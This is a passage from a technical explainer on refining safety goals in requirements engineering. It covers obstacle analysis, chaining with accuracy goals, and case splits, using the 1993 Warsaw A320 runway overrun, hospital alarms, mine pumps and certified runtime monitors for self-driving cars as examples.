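| c achieves d | With the locks released, reverse thrust is available | Engines |

The simplified version of the example has only the first three links, because in it the autopilot directly sets whether reverse thrust is available. In *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* (2018), Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel use the five statements as a refinement, meaning that the statements together imply the requirement. Real systems may have more links. For example, when a driver brakes to switch off the cruise control, the signal passes from the pedal to two sensors, then to the car's stability system, and then to the cruise control.

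Parnas and Madey treat IN and OUT as descriptions of how the devices behave. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues object that these relations are assumptions, because they state what the developers want to be true. The objection is useful in practice because developers can discuss what they expect of a sensor with its supplier. They can't do this for the link between m and r, which depends on roads, tyres and weather.

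The two additional variables separate what the radar's maker can guarantee from a guess about how cars move on roads, which is the part that most needs checking. Without them, developers who followed the advice in the footnote would have written "lane" as a monitored variable. IN would then cover everything from the lane to the radar data, combining the guarantee and the guess in one relation.

### Five sources of gaps

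Gaps between a goal and an agent commonly arise in one of these ways:

- No sensor measures the quantity. A goal to keep miners out of a flooded mine depends on where the miners are, but the textbook pump controller receives signals only about water.
- Somebody treats a stand-in as the thing itself. Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues point out that a train's measured speed may be zero while the train is still moving. If the developers call this measurement "the train's speed", they may build software that opens the doors too early.
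- The effect passes through a person or another organisation. In an example from Letier and van Lamsweerde, hospital software can raise an alarm when a patient's pulse becomes dangerous, but a nurse has to come and help. The software has at best an indirect control path to the patient.
- The information arrives too late. The official report on the 1993 Warsaw accident, in the transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), notes that the control tower received its wind data with a delay. A weather front was crossing the airport at the time, so old data were a poor basis for deciding whether the tailwind was acceptable.
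- Somebody assigns the requirement before anyone has fixed the interfaces. A team may make cruise-control software responsible for following cars in the same lane, and only later choose a radar that cannot detect lanes.

The realizability test exposes most of these gaps if the goal names the real quantity and the lists of what each agent monitors and controls are up to date. It cannot expose a gap when an analyst gives a substitute signal the real quantity's name. For example, if an analyst names the wheel pulse MovingOnRunway, the autopilot monitors a variable of that name, so the goal passes.

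### What happened to the wheel assumption

The assumption MovingOnRunway ⇔ WheelsTurning means that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels, and that a plane with turning wheels is moving on the runway. Aquaplaning breaks the first part, because wheels sliding on water get too little grip to turn. The sensor still reports the state of the wheels correctly and the autopilot still meets its requirement, so no component is at fault.

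The second claim fails if the wheels keep spinning briefly after take-off. The one-way goal doesn't depend on this claim, but a lock that must also prevent reverse thrust in flight depends on it.

The Airbus A320 that crashed at Warsaw had more complicated rules than the textbook plane. The investigators describe a separate condition for each of its three braking devices:

| Device | Condition for use |
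|---|---|
| Spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Reverse thrust | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
| Wheel brakes (normal mode) | Wheel speed on both main legs above 0.8 times a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

The same report is inconsistent about the threshold for the wheel brakes, which it gives elsewhere as 72 knots. Each shock absorber counted as compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, so the two legs together had to carry about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9 tonnes.

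The pilots were banking slightly to the right against the crosswind, so the right leg touched down first, giving them the false impression that the whole aircraft had landed. Four seconds later they set the reverse-thrust levers to full, but the left leg did not touch down for another five seconds, and they could not override the lock. Between the two touchdowns the aircraft covered 755 metres and lost only 16 knots of ground speed, compared with 40 knots in the nine seconds after the second touchdown. The engines reached full reverse thrust about 1,900 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

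Aquaplaning did play a part, but not the part the textbook describes. The investigators concluded that on the last stretch of runway the wheels had locked and were sliding on a cushion of water and steam. Deceleration fell by about 30 per cent over the final 180 metres. This made the aircraft harder to stop but did not cause the delay in reverse thrust.

In the six-variable model, the referenced variable was whether the aircraft was on the ground, the monitored variable was the load on each leg, and the input was the signal from the switches on the shock absorbers. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable and reported no fault in the switches. The link between the load and being on the ground failed, and no component was responsible for that link.

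The pilots had some influence over that link, because a slower, level landing would have put weight on both legs sooner. The flight recorder showed a tailwind of 18 knots at the start of touchdown, above the limit of 10. The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions. They added that the design had limited the crew's use of the braking systems, and that the operations manual had said too little about the extra distance a fast landing needs.

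### Looking for obstacles

Obstacle analysis is a method for finding such failures while a system is still on paper. van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), define an obstacle to a goal G as a statement O that meets two conditions, where Dom again stands for what the analyst knows about the domain:

{O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G

{O, Dom} ⊭ false

The first condition means the goal fails if the obstacle occurs. The second means the obstacle is consistent with the domain, so analysts don't spend time on impossible situations. The same definition applies to assumptions.

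The analyst starts by negating the goal or assumption. van Lamsweerde and Letier use the one-way version of the wheel assumption, MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning. This says that something always holds, so its negation says that at some moment it does not:

◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

Here ∧ means "and". The next step is to ask what wheels need in order to turn. Three necessary conditions are

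WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut

WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked

WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

Each of these also works in reverse: if the plane is aquaplaning, for example, the wheels are not turning. The analyst can therefore replace "the wheels are not turning" in the negated assumption with each of its possible causes, which gives three obstacles:

◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut)

◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked)

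◊ (MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

van Lamsweerde and Letier call this procedure regression. The analyst can repeat it, for instance by asking what causes aquaplaning, until the obstacles are specific enough to act on. The obstacles need not exclude one another. At Warsaw the wheels were both blocked and aquaplaning.

A set of obstacles is complete if the goal must hold whenever none of them occurs. The three above are complete only on the assumption that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels whenever the wheels are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. The analyst tests this assumption by looking for a case where these conditions hold and the wheels still don't turn. The Warsaw landing suggests one. If a plane with one leg on the runway counts as moving on it, the wheels on the other leg may be out, unblocked and clear of the water but not turn, because they aren't touching the runway.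 Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that completeness is always relative to what people know about the domain, so a proof of completeness cannot rule out a case nobody has thought of.

Analysts who don't want to work with formulas can use a checklist, though van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the results are less accurate. If an agent has to monitor something, the analyst asks whether the information could be unavailable, late or wrong. It could be wrong, for example, because the data is corrupted, the units are confused or the agent makes a mistaken inference. The Warsaw pilots wrongly inferred that both legs had touched down when only one had.

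The authors recommend starting from goals already assigned to single agents, because obstacles to high-level goals are too vague. When a goal concerns safety, they recommend searching exhaustively for obstacles. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde later arranged the work as a cycle in which analysts identify obstacles, assess how likely and severe they are, and add countermeasures for the ones that matter. He attributes many missing requirements to a natural tendency to design for an ideal world.

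For aquaplaning, the countermeasures in the 2000 paper would include the following:

- Prevent the obstacle by adding a goal that planes never aquaplane. Part of this goal could go to maintenance staff, who would replace tyres sooner. At Warsaw three of the four main tyres had considerable wear.
- Weaken the assumption so that it covers only planes that are not aquaplaning. The analyst must then weaken the original goal too, which no longer promises reverse thrust on a flooded runway.
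- Give the responsibility to another agent, for example by letting the pilots override the lock. This brings back the risk that someone will unlock reverse thrust in flight.
- Tolerate the obstacle but limit the harm, for example by requiring enough runway to stop without reverse thrust.

The last option is an example of what van Lamsweerde and Letier call strong mitigation, in which the original goal fails but the system still achieves the higher-level goal that the original goal served. In their mine example, the mine floods if water flows in faster than the pump can remove it, but an alarm and a prompt evacuation can still keep the miners from drowning.

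Another option is to replace the subgoals with ones that don't depend on the wheels at all. Compressed shock absorbers are an obvious candidate, since a plane that slides on water still rests its weight on its legs. The new assumption would be

MovingOnRunway ⇒ BothShockAbsorbersCompressed

This assumption needs the same analysis. Both shock absorbers can be compressed only if both legs are on the ground and each carries enough weight. The obstacles are therefore that one leg is still in the air or that the wings still carry most of the plane's weight. The fast, banked landing at Warsaw produced both. Using regression, the designers would have identified these obstacles from two facts about landing gear. To decide what to do about them, they would also have needed to estimate how long either could last and weigh the delay against the danger of unlocking reverse thrust in the air.

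## Splitting a goal by chaining

Chaining splits a goal into two subgoals linked by an intermediate condition. The first requires the trigger to lead to that condition, and the second requires the condition to lead to the target. Chaining suits goals whose trigger one agent can observe and whose target another can set. With reverse thrust, for example, a sensor detects that the wheels are turning and the autopilot unlocks the thrust.

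### The pattern and its proof

Take an Achieve goal with trigger P and target T:

P ⇒ ◊ T

Chaining replaces it with two subgoals through a milestone M:

P ⇒ ◊ M

M ⇒ ◊ T

To prove that the two subgoals imply the goal, suppose P holds in some state. By the first subgoal, M holds in that state or a later one. By the second, T holds in the same state as M or a later one, and therefore in the same state as P or a later one.

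The other form applies to an invariant, a goal that relates conditions within a single state. A ⇒ C becomes

A ⇒ B

B ⇒ C

In any state where A holds, B holds, and therefore C holds. An analyst can split each subgoal again in the same way, so a chain can have any number of links.

The names of these patterns overlap. Letier and van Lamsweerde's 2002 catalogue of repairs lists "split by chaining" beside "split with milestone" twice, once for lack of monitorability and once for lack of controllability. They define the milestone tactic, which is the Achieve form above, but leave the details of chaining to Letier's doctoral thesis. In 2000, they had used "milestone" for a split of an invariant and credited the pattern to Darimont and van Lamsweerde's *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration* (1996). In the 2002 catalogue, "milestone" probably refers only to splits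 of Achieve goals, and "chaining" to splits of invariants. The reasoning is the same in both cases, so "chaining" is a convenient name for either.

### Repairing a lack of monitorability

The reverse-thrust split is a chain with two intermediate conditions, the turning of the wheels and the sensor's pulse:

MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsPulseOn

WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ ReverseThrustEnabled

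The pulse works well as an intermediate condition because one agent controls it and the next agent monitors it. No agent controls the turning of the wheels, so the first link remains a domain assumption.

Letier and van Lamsweerde get from the wheels to the pulse by a tactic they call "introduce accuracy goal". The analyst starts with a variable *m* that the agent cannot monitor and looks for an "image" of it, *im*, that the agent can. If the goal contains a condition p(*m*), the analyst replaces it with a condition q(*im*) and adds the accuracy goal

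q(im) ⇔ p(m)

When p(*m*) is the trigger of the goal, this is chaining with a double arrow in the first link. The double arrow makes the tactic more general, because an analyst can replace a condition with an equivalent one anywhere in a formula. A single arrow works only in some positions. For example, if the unmonitorable condition is negated, the proof needs the reverse arrow.

A stronger version of the accuracy goal requires the two variables to be equal at all times, □ (im = m), which is often more than necessary. A speedometer that always reads 5 per cent low violates this whenever the train is moving, but it does satisfy "the measured speed is non-zero if and only if the train's speed is non-zero", which is enough for a rule about closing doors.

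### The two halves of an accuracy goal

The accuracy goal for the wheel sensor combines two statements:

WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsPulseOn

WheelsPulseOn ⇒ WheelsTurning

The proof of the reverse-thrust goal uses only the first. If the wheels turn and no pulse comes, the autopilot may leave reverse thrust locked when the plane needs it, so the safety goal can fail. If a pulse comes while the wheels are still, the safety goal is not at risk, but the autopilot unlocks reverse thrust needlessly. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call anything that breaks an accuracy goal an inaccuracy obstacle. Here there are two, and an analyst should assess them separately:

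◊ (WheelsTurning ∧ ¬WheelsPulseOn)

◊ (WheelsPulseOn ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

The harm from needless action depends on the action. In van Lamsweerde's example, the goal is that train doors stay closed while the train is moving. The chain runs from movement to non-zero speed, then to a non-zero measurement, and then to closed doors. If the instrument reads zero on a moving train, the doors may open and someone may fall out, whereas a reading above zero on a stationary train usually just makes the passengers wait.

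Needless action is much more dangerous with reverse thrust, because it could happen in the air. Preventing it takes a second safety goal, with a chain of its own:

InFlight ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning

¬WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsPulseOn

¬WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ ¬ReverseThrustEnabled

The middle link is logically equivalent to WheelsPulseOn ⇒ WheelsTurning, the half of the accuracy goal that the first chain did not use. The last link is a new requirement on the autopilot, since the original requirement allowed it to enable reverse thrust without a pulse. An engineer who knew only about the first goal might choose a very sensitive sensor that hardly ever misses a turning wheel. That sensor would be a bad choice for the second goal, because vibration sometimes makes it send a pulse.

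Accuracy goals can also include tolerances, as Letier and van Lamsweerde note. Suppose a gauge in the mine measures the water level to within ε:

|MeasuredLevel − WaterLevel| ≤ ε

When the water is at the level High, a gauge with tolerance ε may read as little as High − ε, so the controller must act at that reading to be sure of starting the pump in time. The gauge can also read too high, so the pump may start when the water is only at High − 2ε. For example, if High is 200 centimetres and the tolerance is 5 centimetres, the controller must act at a reading of 195, and the pump may start when the water is at 190. A more accurate gauge would reduce the needless pumping. Raising the threshold without improving the gauge would also reduce it, but the pump might then start too late.

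### Repairing a lack of controllability

Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate the milestone tactic with hospital software that monitors patients. The goal is that a nurse intervenes whenever a patient's pulse leaves its safe range:

PulseUnsafe ⇒ ◊ NurseIntervenes

The alarm that the software can raise becomes the milestone:

PulseUnsafe ⇒ ◊ AlarmRaisedAtBed

AlarmRaisedAtBed ⇒ ◊ NurseIntervenes

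In the full version of these formulas, the alarm has a location, which must match the patient's bed number. The milestone has to include this information because the nurse's subgoal starts from the alarm alone. If the milestone were just "an alarm is raised somewhere", the second link could hold only if nurses attended every patient after every alarm.

The first subgoal still has a gap, because the software doesn't directly monitor the patient's pulse, safe range or bed number. Letier and van Lamsweerde close this gap by adding an internal record of each patient and an accuracy goal requiring the record to match the patient. The complete chain runs from patient to record to alarm to nurse. The goals for the alarm and the nurse also need deadlines, because otherwise the time allowed to achieve them would be unbounded.

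Their catalogue also contains "introduce actuation goal", the counterpart for controllability of introducing an accuracy goal. The controller of the mine pump sets a switch but not the motor, so the analyst splits the goal about the motor into

HighWaterSignal = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

PumpSwitch = On ⇒ PumpMotor = On

The second line is the actuation goal. The hospital alarm depends on one too, because the software only sends a signal and a buzzer has to sound. Engineers can support an actuation goal by testing the device. A nurse, however, may be busy with another patient or may decide that the alarm is false, so the link from the alarm to the nurse needs different evidence, such as staffing levels and records of nurses' response times.

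The two subgoals are also stricter than the goal they replace. A nurse already at the bedside when the pulse becomes unsafe could satisfy the original goal without an alarm, but the first subgoal still requires one. The second requires a nurse to respond to every alarm, including false ones. An analyst could excuse nurses from false alarms by restricting the second subgoal to alarms that follow an unsafe pulse, and the proof would still work. But the nurses couldn't use this exemption, because they can't tell which alarms are false until they reach the patient.

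### Adding up the delays

If a goal has a deadline, the links must share it. With delays d₁ and d₂, the subgoals are

P ⇒ ◊≤d₁ M

M ⇒ ◊≤d₂ T

Together they imply P ⇒ ◊≤d T if d₁ + d₂ ≤ d. The milestone comes at most d₁ after the trigger and the target at most d₂ after the milestone, so the target comes at most d₁ + d₂ after the trigger.

Suppose a nurse must reach the patient within 180 seconds. The hospital might allow 5 seconds for updating the record, 5 for raising the alarm and 170 for the nurse to arrive. If the programmers make the software wait 20 seconds to confirm that the pulse is unsafe, there will be fewer false alarms, but the nurse will have only 150 seconds. The programmers can't make this change by themselves, because if the nurse is still allowed 170 seconds, the whole chain could take 200.

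Goals about the next state need the same care, because A ⇒ ○ B and B ⇒ ○ C imply that C holds two time units after A. That is too late if the original goal was A ⇒ ○ C. The reverse-thrust chain avoids this delay by assuming that the pulse comes in the same state in which the wheels turn. If the pulse lags by k units, reverse thrust becomes available k + 1 units after the plane starts moving on the runway. The analyst then has to relax the original goal or choose a longer time unit.

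It would be a mistake to describe this lag with a deadline, as in

WheelsTurning ⇒ ◊≤k WheelsPulseOn

With k = 1, a pulse that is on only in alternate states satisfies this formula. The autopilot could then lock reverse thrust in every other state while the plane was still moving, but the original goal requires reverse thrust to be available after every state in which the plane moves on the runway. The accuracy goal should therefore require the pulse to be on exactly when the wheels were turning k units earlier. Reverse thrust then stays available, after an initial delay, for as long as the wheels turn.

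### Adding up the failure rates

The links together imply the goal, so it can fail only if at least one link fails. The probability that at least one link fails is at most the sum of the links' failure probabilities (the union bound).

Here is an example with invented figures, all per landing:

| Link | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning | 0.001 |
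| If the wheels are turning, the pulse is on | 0.0001 |
| If the pulse is on, reverse thrust is available in the next state | 0.0002 |
| Upper bound for the whole chain | 0.0013 |

The bound holds even if the links do not fail independently, for example because the same rain that makes the wheels slide also damages the sensor. If the failures were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.999 × 0.9999 × 0.9998, or about 0.0012997, which is only slightly below the bound. If they overlapped as much as possible, the probability would be 0.001.

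The table also shows that the assumption about wheels is the link that most needs work. Halving its failure rate would lower the bound from 0.0013 to 0.0008, whereas a sensor that failed a tenth as often would lower it only to 0.00121. A project team might still improve the sensor first, because it can buy a better one but can't control how wet the runway is.

How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the two sensors fail independently. If the autopilot accepts a pulse from either sensor, both must fail before it misses a turning wheel. With independent failures, the probability of this is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. If every failure has a single cause that disables both sensors, the probability is still 0.0001. The second sensor could also double the risk of a stray pulse, because either sensor can now unlock reverse thrust by mistake.

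An assumption can also fail much more often in some conditions than it does on average. Suppose one landing in twenty is on a wet runway, and the assumption about wheels fails only there. An overall failure rate of 0.001 then means a rate of 0.02 on wet runways. The bound of 0.0013 is still correct for all landings taken together, but it doesn't apply to wet landings alone. The bound also doesn't account for any assumption the analyst left out, because omitting one has the same effect on the sum as giving it a failure rate of zero.

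### Perception as the weak link

Chaining can easily remove a gap on paper. The analyst picks a signal the software can read and adds an accuracy goal, which requires the signal to be correct. The logic is valid whichever signal the analyst picks, but the difficulty of the original goal may have moved into the accuracy goal.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in self-driving cars. It calls a safety case for such a car a chain of many links, covering the software, the physical surroundings and the people involved. Each link needs its own justification. (The lead author is Daniel Jackson of MIT, not the Michael Jackson who distinguished requirements from specifications.)

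Engineers often strengthen the software link with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks what the main controller proposes to do and overrules it if necessary. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. This works well when the controller is the most complicated part of the system. In a self-driving car, Jackson and colleagues argue, perception is more complicated and more likely to fail. In a simple form, the chain for avoiding a collision is

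ObstacleNear ⇒ ObstacleReported

ObstacleReported ⇒ ○ Braking

A monitor that takes its reports from the car's perception system establishes only the second link. Jackson and colleagues saw two obstacles to proving the first. Developers use machine learning for perception because they can't write a precise specification of what it should report. In addition, the verification tools available in 2021 could not handle neural networks as large as those used in cars.

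The obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simple perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because they wanted the monitor to have three properties:

- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the proposed action would be unsafe.
- Sensitive: it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

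Sensitivity and tolerance correspond to the two halves of an accuracy goal. A sensitive monitor doesn't miss obstacles, and a tolerant one doesn't react to obstacles that aren't there. Either is easy alone. A monitor that never lets the car move is perfectly sensitive, like the pump controller that never switches the pump off, and one that never intervenes is perfectly tolerant. Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor needs sophisticated perception to be both, and that this makes it too complex to verify.

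Their main example is snow. A lidar unit measures distances by bouncing laser light off its surroundings, and snowflakes near the car reflect the light too. A monitor that brakes for a few nearby reflections will brake for snow on an empty road, but one that brakes only when at least 10 per cent of the reflections are close will miss a motorcycle that takes up less of the view than that. A program that distinguishes snow from motorcycles could do better, but somebody would have to verify it.

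Existing systems illustrate this conflict. Automatic emergency braking relies on radar and may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it isn't fully sensitive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, can be both sensitive and tolerant when it uses the car's full perception system, but the result is unlikely to be verifiable. These examples make the conflict plausible but don't prove it is unavoidable. The argument depends on how much code engineers can verify, and better tools would weaken it. Verification certainly took a lot of work when Jackson and colleagues wrote. They cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

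### Checking evidence instead of finding it

Jackson and colleagues propose a monitor that checks evidence from the main controller instead of doing perception itself. The controller has to send a certificate containing its proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to send but cannot invent any. The monitor intervenes if the evidence is inadequate. Checking the evidence can be simple even though finding good evidence may take complicated software.

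In the snow example, the controller filters out the reflections it attributes to snowflakes and sends the rest to the monitor. Each remaining reflection shows that the line from the lidar unit to the point it came from is clear. The monitor checks that every point is at least the car's stopping distance away, that the points extend across the whole cross-section of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If all this holds, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

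The chain has changed:

ObstacleNear ⇒ ¬CertificateAccepted

¬CertificateAccepted ⇒ ○ Intervention

Perception now affects safety much less. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and leaves out its reflections, the certificate has a hole and the monitor rejects it. If the controller fails to recognise snow, the certificate contains points that are too close, and the monitor rejects that too. Both errors lead to an intervention instead of a collision, although the second intervention is unnecessary.

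The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates when only confetti was in the way. When the researchers altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. By the paper's own definitions, the confetti test concerns tolerance and the cable test concerns sensitivity, but the paper swaps the labels. The researchers also proved by hand that the monitor's code is correct, and used an automated solver to check the geometrical argument for up to 100 points.

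The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller's side had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Two general-purpose libraries accounted for 2,064 of the controller's lines, and the other 98 were the researchers' own code for generating certificates. Verifying the snow filter would still require verifying the parts of the libraries it uses, and a real car's perception software would be far larger.

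The proof supports only part of Jackson and colleagues' conclusion that their monitor can be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive together. It shows that the monitor will not accept a certificate if a large enough obstacle is close, but not that the controller will produce a good certificate whenever the road is clear. Tolerance therefore still depends on unverified software. The researchers acknowledge that a bug in the controller can cause an intervention when the proposed action is safe, and that this is more serious when intervening is itself risky. Sudden braking on a motorway is an example.

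The safety side also has a new weak link, because passing the monitor's checks does not guarantee safe driving. A tall, thin pole or a slanting object can fit through the permitted gaps. The certificate describes obstacles at only one moment, so it does not protect against a pedestrian who steps into the road a second later. The monitor checks the region that the certificate identifies as the lane, so if the lane is somewhere else, the evidence may be sound but concern the wrong piece of road. Jackson and colleagues designed a separate certificate for lane detection but had not formally verified it.

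Their approach also requires a controller that can produce checkable reasons for its actions. Some developers instead train a single neural network to turn sensor readings directly into steering commands. Such a network does not identify obstacles or lanes as separate steps, so it produces no obvious evidence for a certificate.

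## Splitting a goal by case

Splitting a goal by case divides up the situations in which the goal applies. An agent has to act only in the situations assigned to it, unlike in a chain, where every agent has to do its part every time. For example, the computers of the A320 that crashed at Warsaw raised the spoilers if both main landing gear legs carried enough weight or if the wheels on both were turning fast enough.

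### One subgoal for each case

Take an Achieve goal P ⇒ ◊ T. The analyst chooses cases C₁, …, Cₙ, gives each its own target, and writes one subgoal per case:

P ∧ Cᵢ ⇒ ◊ Tᵢ

The subgoals imply the goal if two side conditions hold:

P ⇒ C₁ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ

Tᵢ ⇒ T, for every i

The first means that the cases cover every state in which P holds. The second means that reaching the target of any case also reaches T. For the proof, suppose P holds in some state. Because the cases cover P, at least one case Cᵢ also holds in that state. Its subgoal guarantees that Tᵢ holds in that state or a later one, and T holds whenever Tᵢ does.

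The same reasoning works for invariants, goals about the next state and goals with deadlines. The time before a deadline has to be divided among the links of a chain, but each case can take all of it, because the cases don't have to be achieved one after another.

Warsaw shows what happens when a case is missing. The rule for the spoilers covers every landing only if

MovingOnRunway ⇒ BothLegsLoaded ∨ BothWheelsFast

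For nine seconds the aircraft had only its right leg on the runway. Neither case held, because each required both legs. If an aircraft on one leg counts as moving on the runway, the goal failed even though the computers met both subgoals.

An analyst can guarantee coverage by adding a final case, "none of the above", but some agent must then meet that case's subgoal. In this example, the agent would have to raise the spoilers on an aircraft that has touched down too lightly to satisfy either condition. Load and wheel speed signals may not distinguish such an aircraft from one that is still flying.

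### Overlapping cases

The proof allows more than one case to hold at a time. After an ordinary landing, both legs are loaded and both sets of wheels are turning fast, and either condition is enough for the computers to raise the spoilers. This overlap improves safety because one signal can fail without harm.

Overlap causes trouble when the cases have conflicting targets. Suppose a car has to avoid an obstacle. One subgoal requires it to steer left in the next state if the left lane is free, and another requires it to steer right if the right lane is free. Steering either way avoids the obstacle, so both targets satisfy the side condition. But if both lanes are free, the car cannot meet both subgoals. Overlap also makes responsibility unclear when different people are responsible for different cases, because each may leave the job to the other.

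The usual way to remove the overlap is to give one case priority, for example by changing the second case to "the right lane is free and the left lane is not". But whoever is responsible for steering right then also has to know whether the left lane is free.

### Knowing which case applies

Letier and van Lamsweerde list splitting by cases among their repairs for both lack of monitorability and lack of controllability. It suits goals that no single agent can ensure all the time, but that some agent can ensure in each situation. Suppose a hospital patient has a bedside monitor with a cable and a portable monitor to wear when walking about. Neither monitor can be responsible for

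PulseUnsafe ⇒ ◊ NurseAlerted

because each has access to the patient's pulse for only part of the day. If an alarm from either monitor is enough to alert a nurse, the analyst can replace the goal with

PulseUnsafe ∧ InBed ⇒ ◊ BedsideAlarm

PulseUnsafe ∧ ¬InBed ⇒ ◊ PortableAlarm

The same method works when the difficulty is acting rather than observing. *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, 2013) splits the task of mobilising an ambulance by the ambulance's location. Dispatchers can reach a crew at its station by fax or phone, but need another way to reach a crew on the road.

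The split has created a new demand, however. Both hospital subgoals mention whether the patient is in bed, which the original goal did not. A monitor with no access to that fact lacks monitorability for its subgoal, even if it measures the pulse perfectly. The analyst has several ways to deal with this:

- Add a sensor, such as a pressure pad in the mattress, with an accuracy goal. If the pad wrongly indicates that the patient is in bed, the portable monitor stays silent and the bedside monitor has no pulse to measure. If each monitor has its own pad, the two may disagree, and then either both raise the alarm or neither does.
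- Define the cases by something the agents can observe, such as whether the bedside cable is connected. Coverage still holds, since the cable is either connected or not. But the bedside subgoal now also applies when somebody has connected the cable to the wrong patient.
- Drop the case condition and have each monitor raise the alarm whenever it detects an unsafe pulse. The resulting subgoals are stronger than the ones they replace, so the proof still works. The price is more false alarms, for instance when the patient gets up and the bedside monitor interprets a loose cable as a stopped heart.

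The Warsaw computers had no case condition to check, because they raised the spoilers on either signal.

### Two agents and one switch

The hospital monitors have separate alarms, but often the agents for different cases have to influence the same thing. Suppose software runs the mine pump in automatic mode and a human operator runs it in manual mode. A split by mode would make each of them responsible for turning on the same switch. Since a variable can have only one controlling agent, the analyst gives each of them a separate command and adds a third agent that combines the two:

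HighWaterSignal = On ∧ Mode = Auto ⇒ ○ AutoCommand = On

HighWaterSignal = On ∧ Mode = Manual ⇒ ○ ManualCommand = On

AutoCommand = On ∨ ManualCommand = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On

The third line serves as the second side condition, which is needed because a command alone does not turn on the switch. Like any extra link in a chain, it adds a time unit, which the original goal has to allow for.

This combiner doesn't need the mode as an input, but it runs the pump if either command is on. If methane builds up and the pump has to stop, the off-duty agent can keep it running by mistake. If the combiner required both commands to be on, either agent could stop the pump, but the off-duty agent could also prevent it from starting.

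A selector avoids both problems by copying the software's command in automatic mode and the operator's in manual mode. It has to monitor the mode, and it does so one time unit later than the agents did. Suppose the high-water signal comes on in automatic mode, and the operator changes to manual one unit later. The software's command is now on, but the selector is copying the operator's, which is still off. If the signal is still on, the operator's subgoal applies, and the pump starts one unit late. If the signal lasted only one unit, the pump doesn't start, even though the software and the operator have both met their subgoals.

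The combiner is part of every case, whatever its design. If it fails, neither the software nor the operator can start the pump, so a second agent adds no protection against that fault.

### When the case changes midway

Changes of case matter more when a goal takes minutes to achieve. Suppose a nurse must reach a patient within 180 seconds of the patient's pulse becoming unsafe, and the hospital splits this goal by ward. 100 seconds after a patient's pulse becomes unsafe, a porter moves the patient from ward A to ward B. The subgoal for ward A still applies, because the patient was there when the pulse became unsafe, but the nurse in ward A may no longer be able to reach the patient in time. If the pulse is still unsafe on arrival in ward B, the subgoal for ward B applies too, with a new deadline of 180 seconds. The nurse in ward B can meet that deadline by arriving as late as 280 seconds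 after the pulse first became unsafe.

The split is logically valid because the original goal fails only if the nurse in ward A misses a deadline. But it gives that nurse a subgoal that someone else can make impossible to meet.

One solution is to prevent the case from changing until the agent has finished. A refinement pattern that van Lamsweerde calls case-driven includes a subgoal of this kind. It differs from the pattern above in having a single case D, which doesn't have to hold at the start but must come about later:

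P ⇒ ◊ D

P ∧ D ⇒ ◊ T

P ⇒ P W T

In the last line, W means "unless", so P keeps holding unless T occurs. In his example, P means that a train is on a certain block of track, D that its signal is set to go, and T that the train is on the next block. To prove that T follows, suppose it never does. Then P holds forever by the third subgoal, and D holds at some point by the first. Both hold at that point, so T follows by the second subgoal, which contradicts the supposition.

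Van Lamsweerde shows that the third subgoal is easy to forget. Without it, the train might leave its block before the signal changed, and the second subgoal would never apply. A checking tool found such a counterexample, in which the train went back to the previous block. The equivalent rule for the hospital would be that nobody moves a patient between the alarm and the nurse's arrival.

Sometimes the move can't wait. The hospital could then count the time already used against the limit for the nurse in ward B, leaving 80 seconds instead of 180, but this works only if somebody reports when the emergency began and 80 seconds is enough. It could also make the cases overlap, so that the nurse from ward A stays responsible, and follows the patient if necessary, until the nurse from ward B has taken over. This takes more staff time but ensures that somebody is responsible throughout the move.

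### Adding up the cases

If the cases don't overlap, the overall failure rate is the sum of each case's share multiplied by the failure rate within it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give the corresponding rule for success with two disjoint cases:

P(G) = P(C) × P(G₁) + (1 − P(C)) × P(G₂)

Here P(G₁) and P(G₂) are the probabilities of success in the two cases. In their example, the ambulance is at its station 60 per cent of the time. The fax works with probability 0.90 and the phone with probability 0.95. Either is enough, so the dispatchers succeed with probability 0.995. On the road they succeed with probability 0.98. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.995 + 0.4 × 0.98, or 0.989. (The paper prints 0.984, but its next result fits 0.989.)

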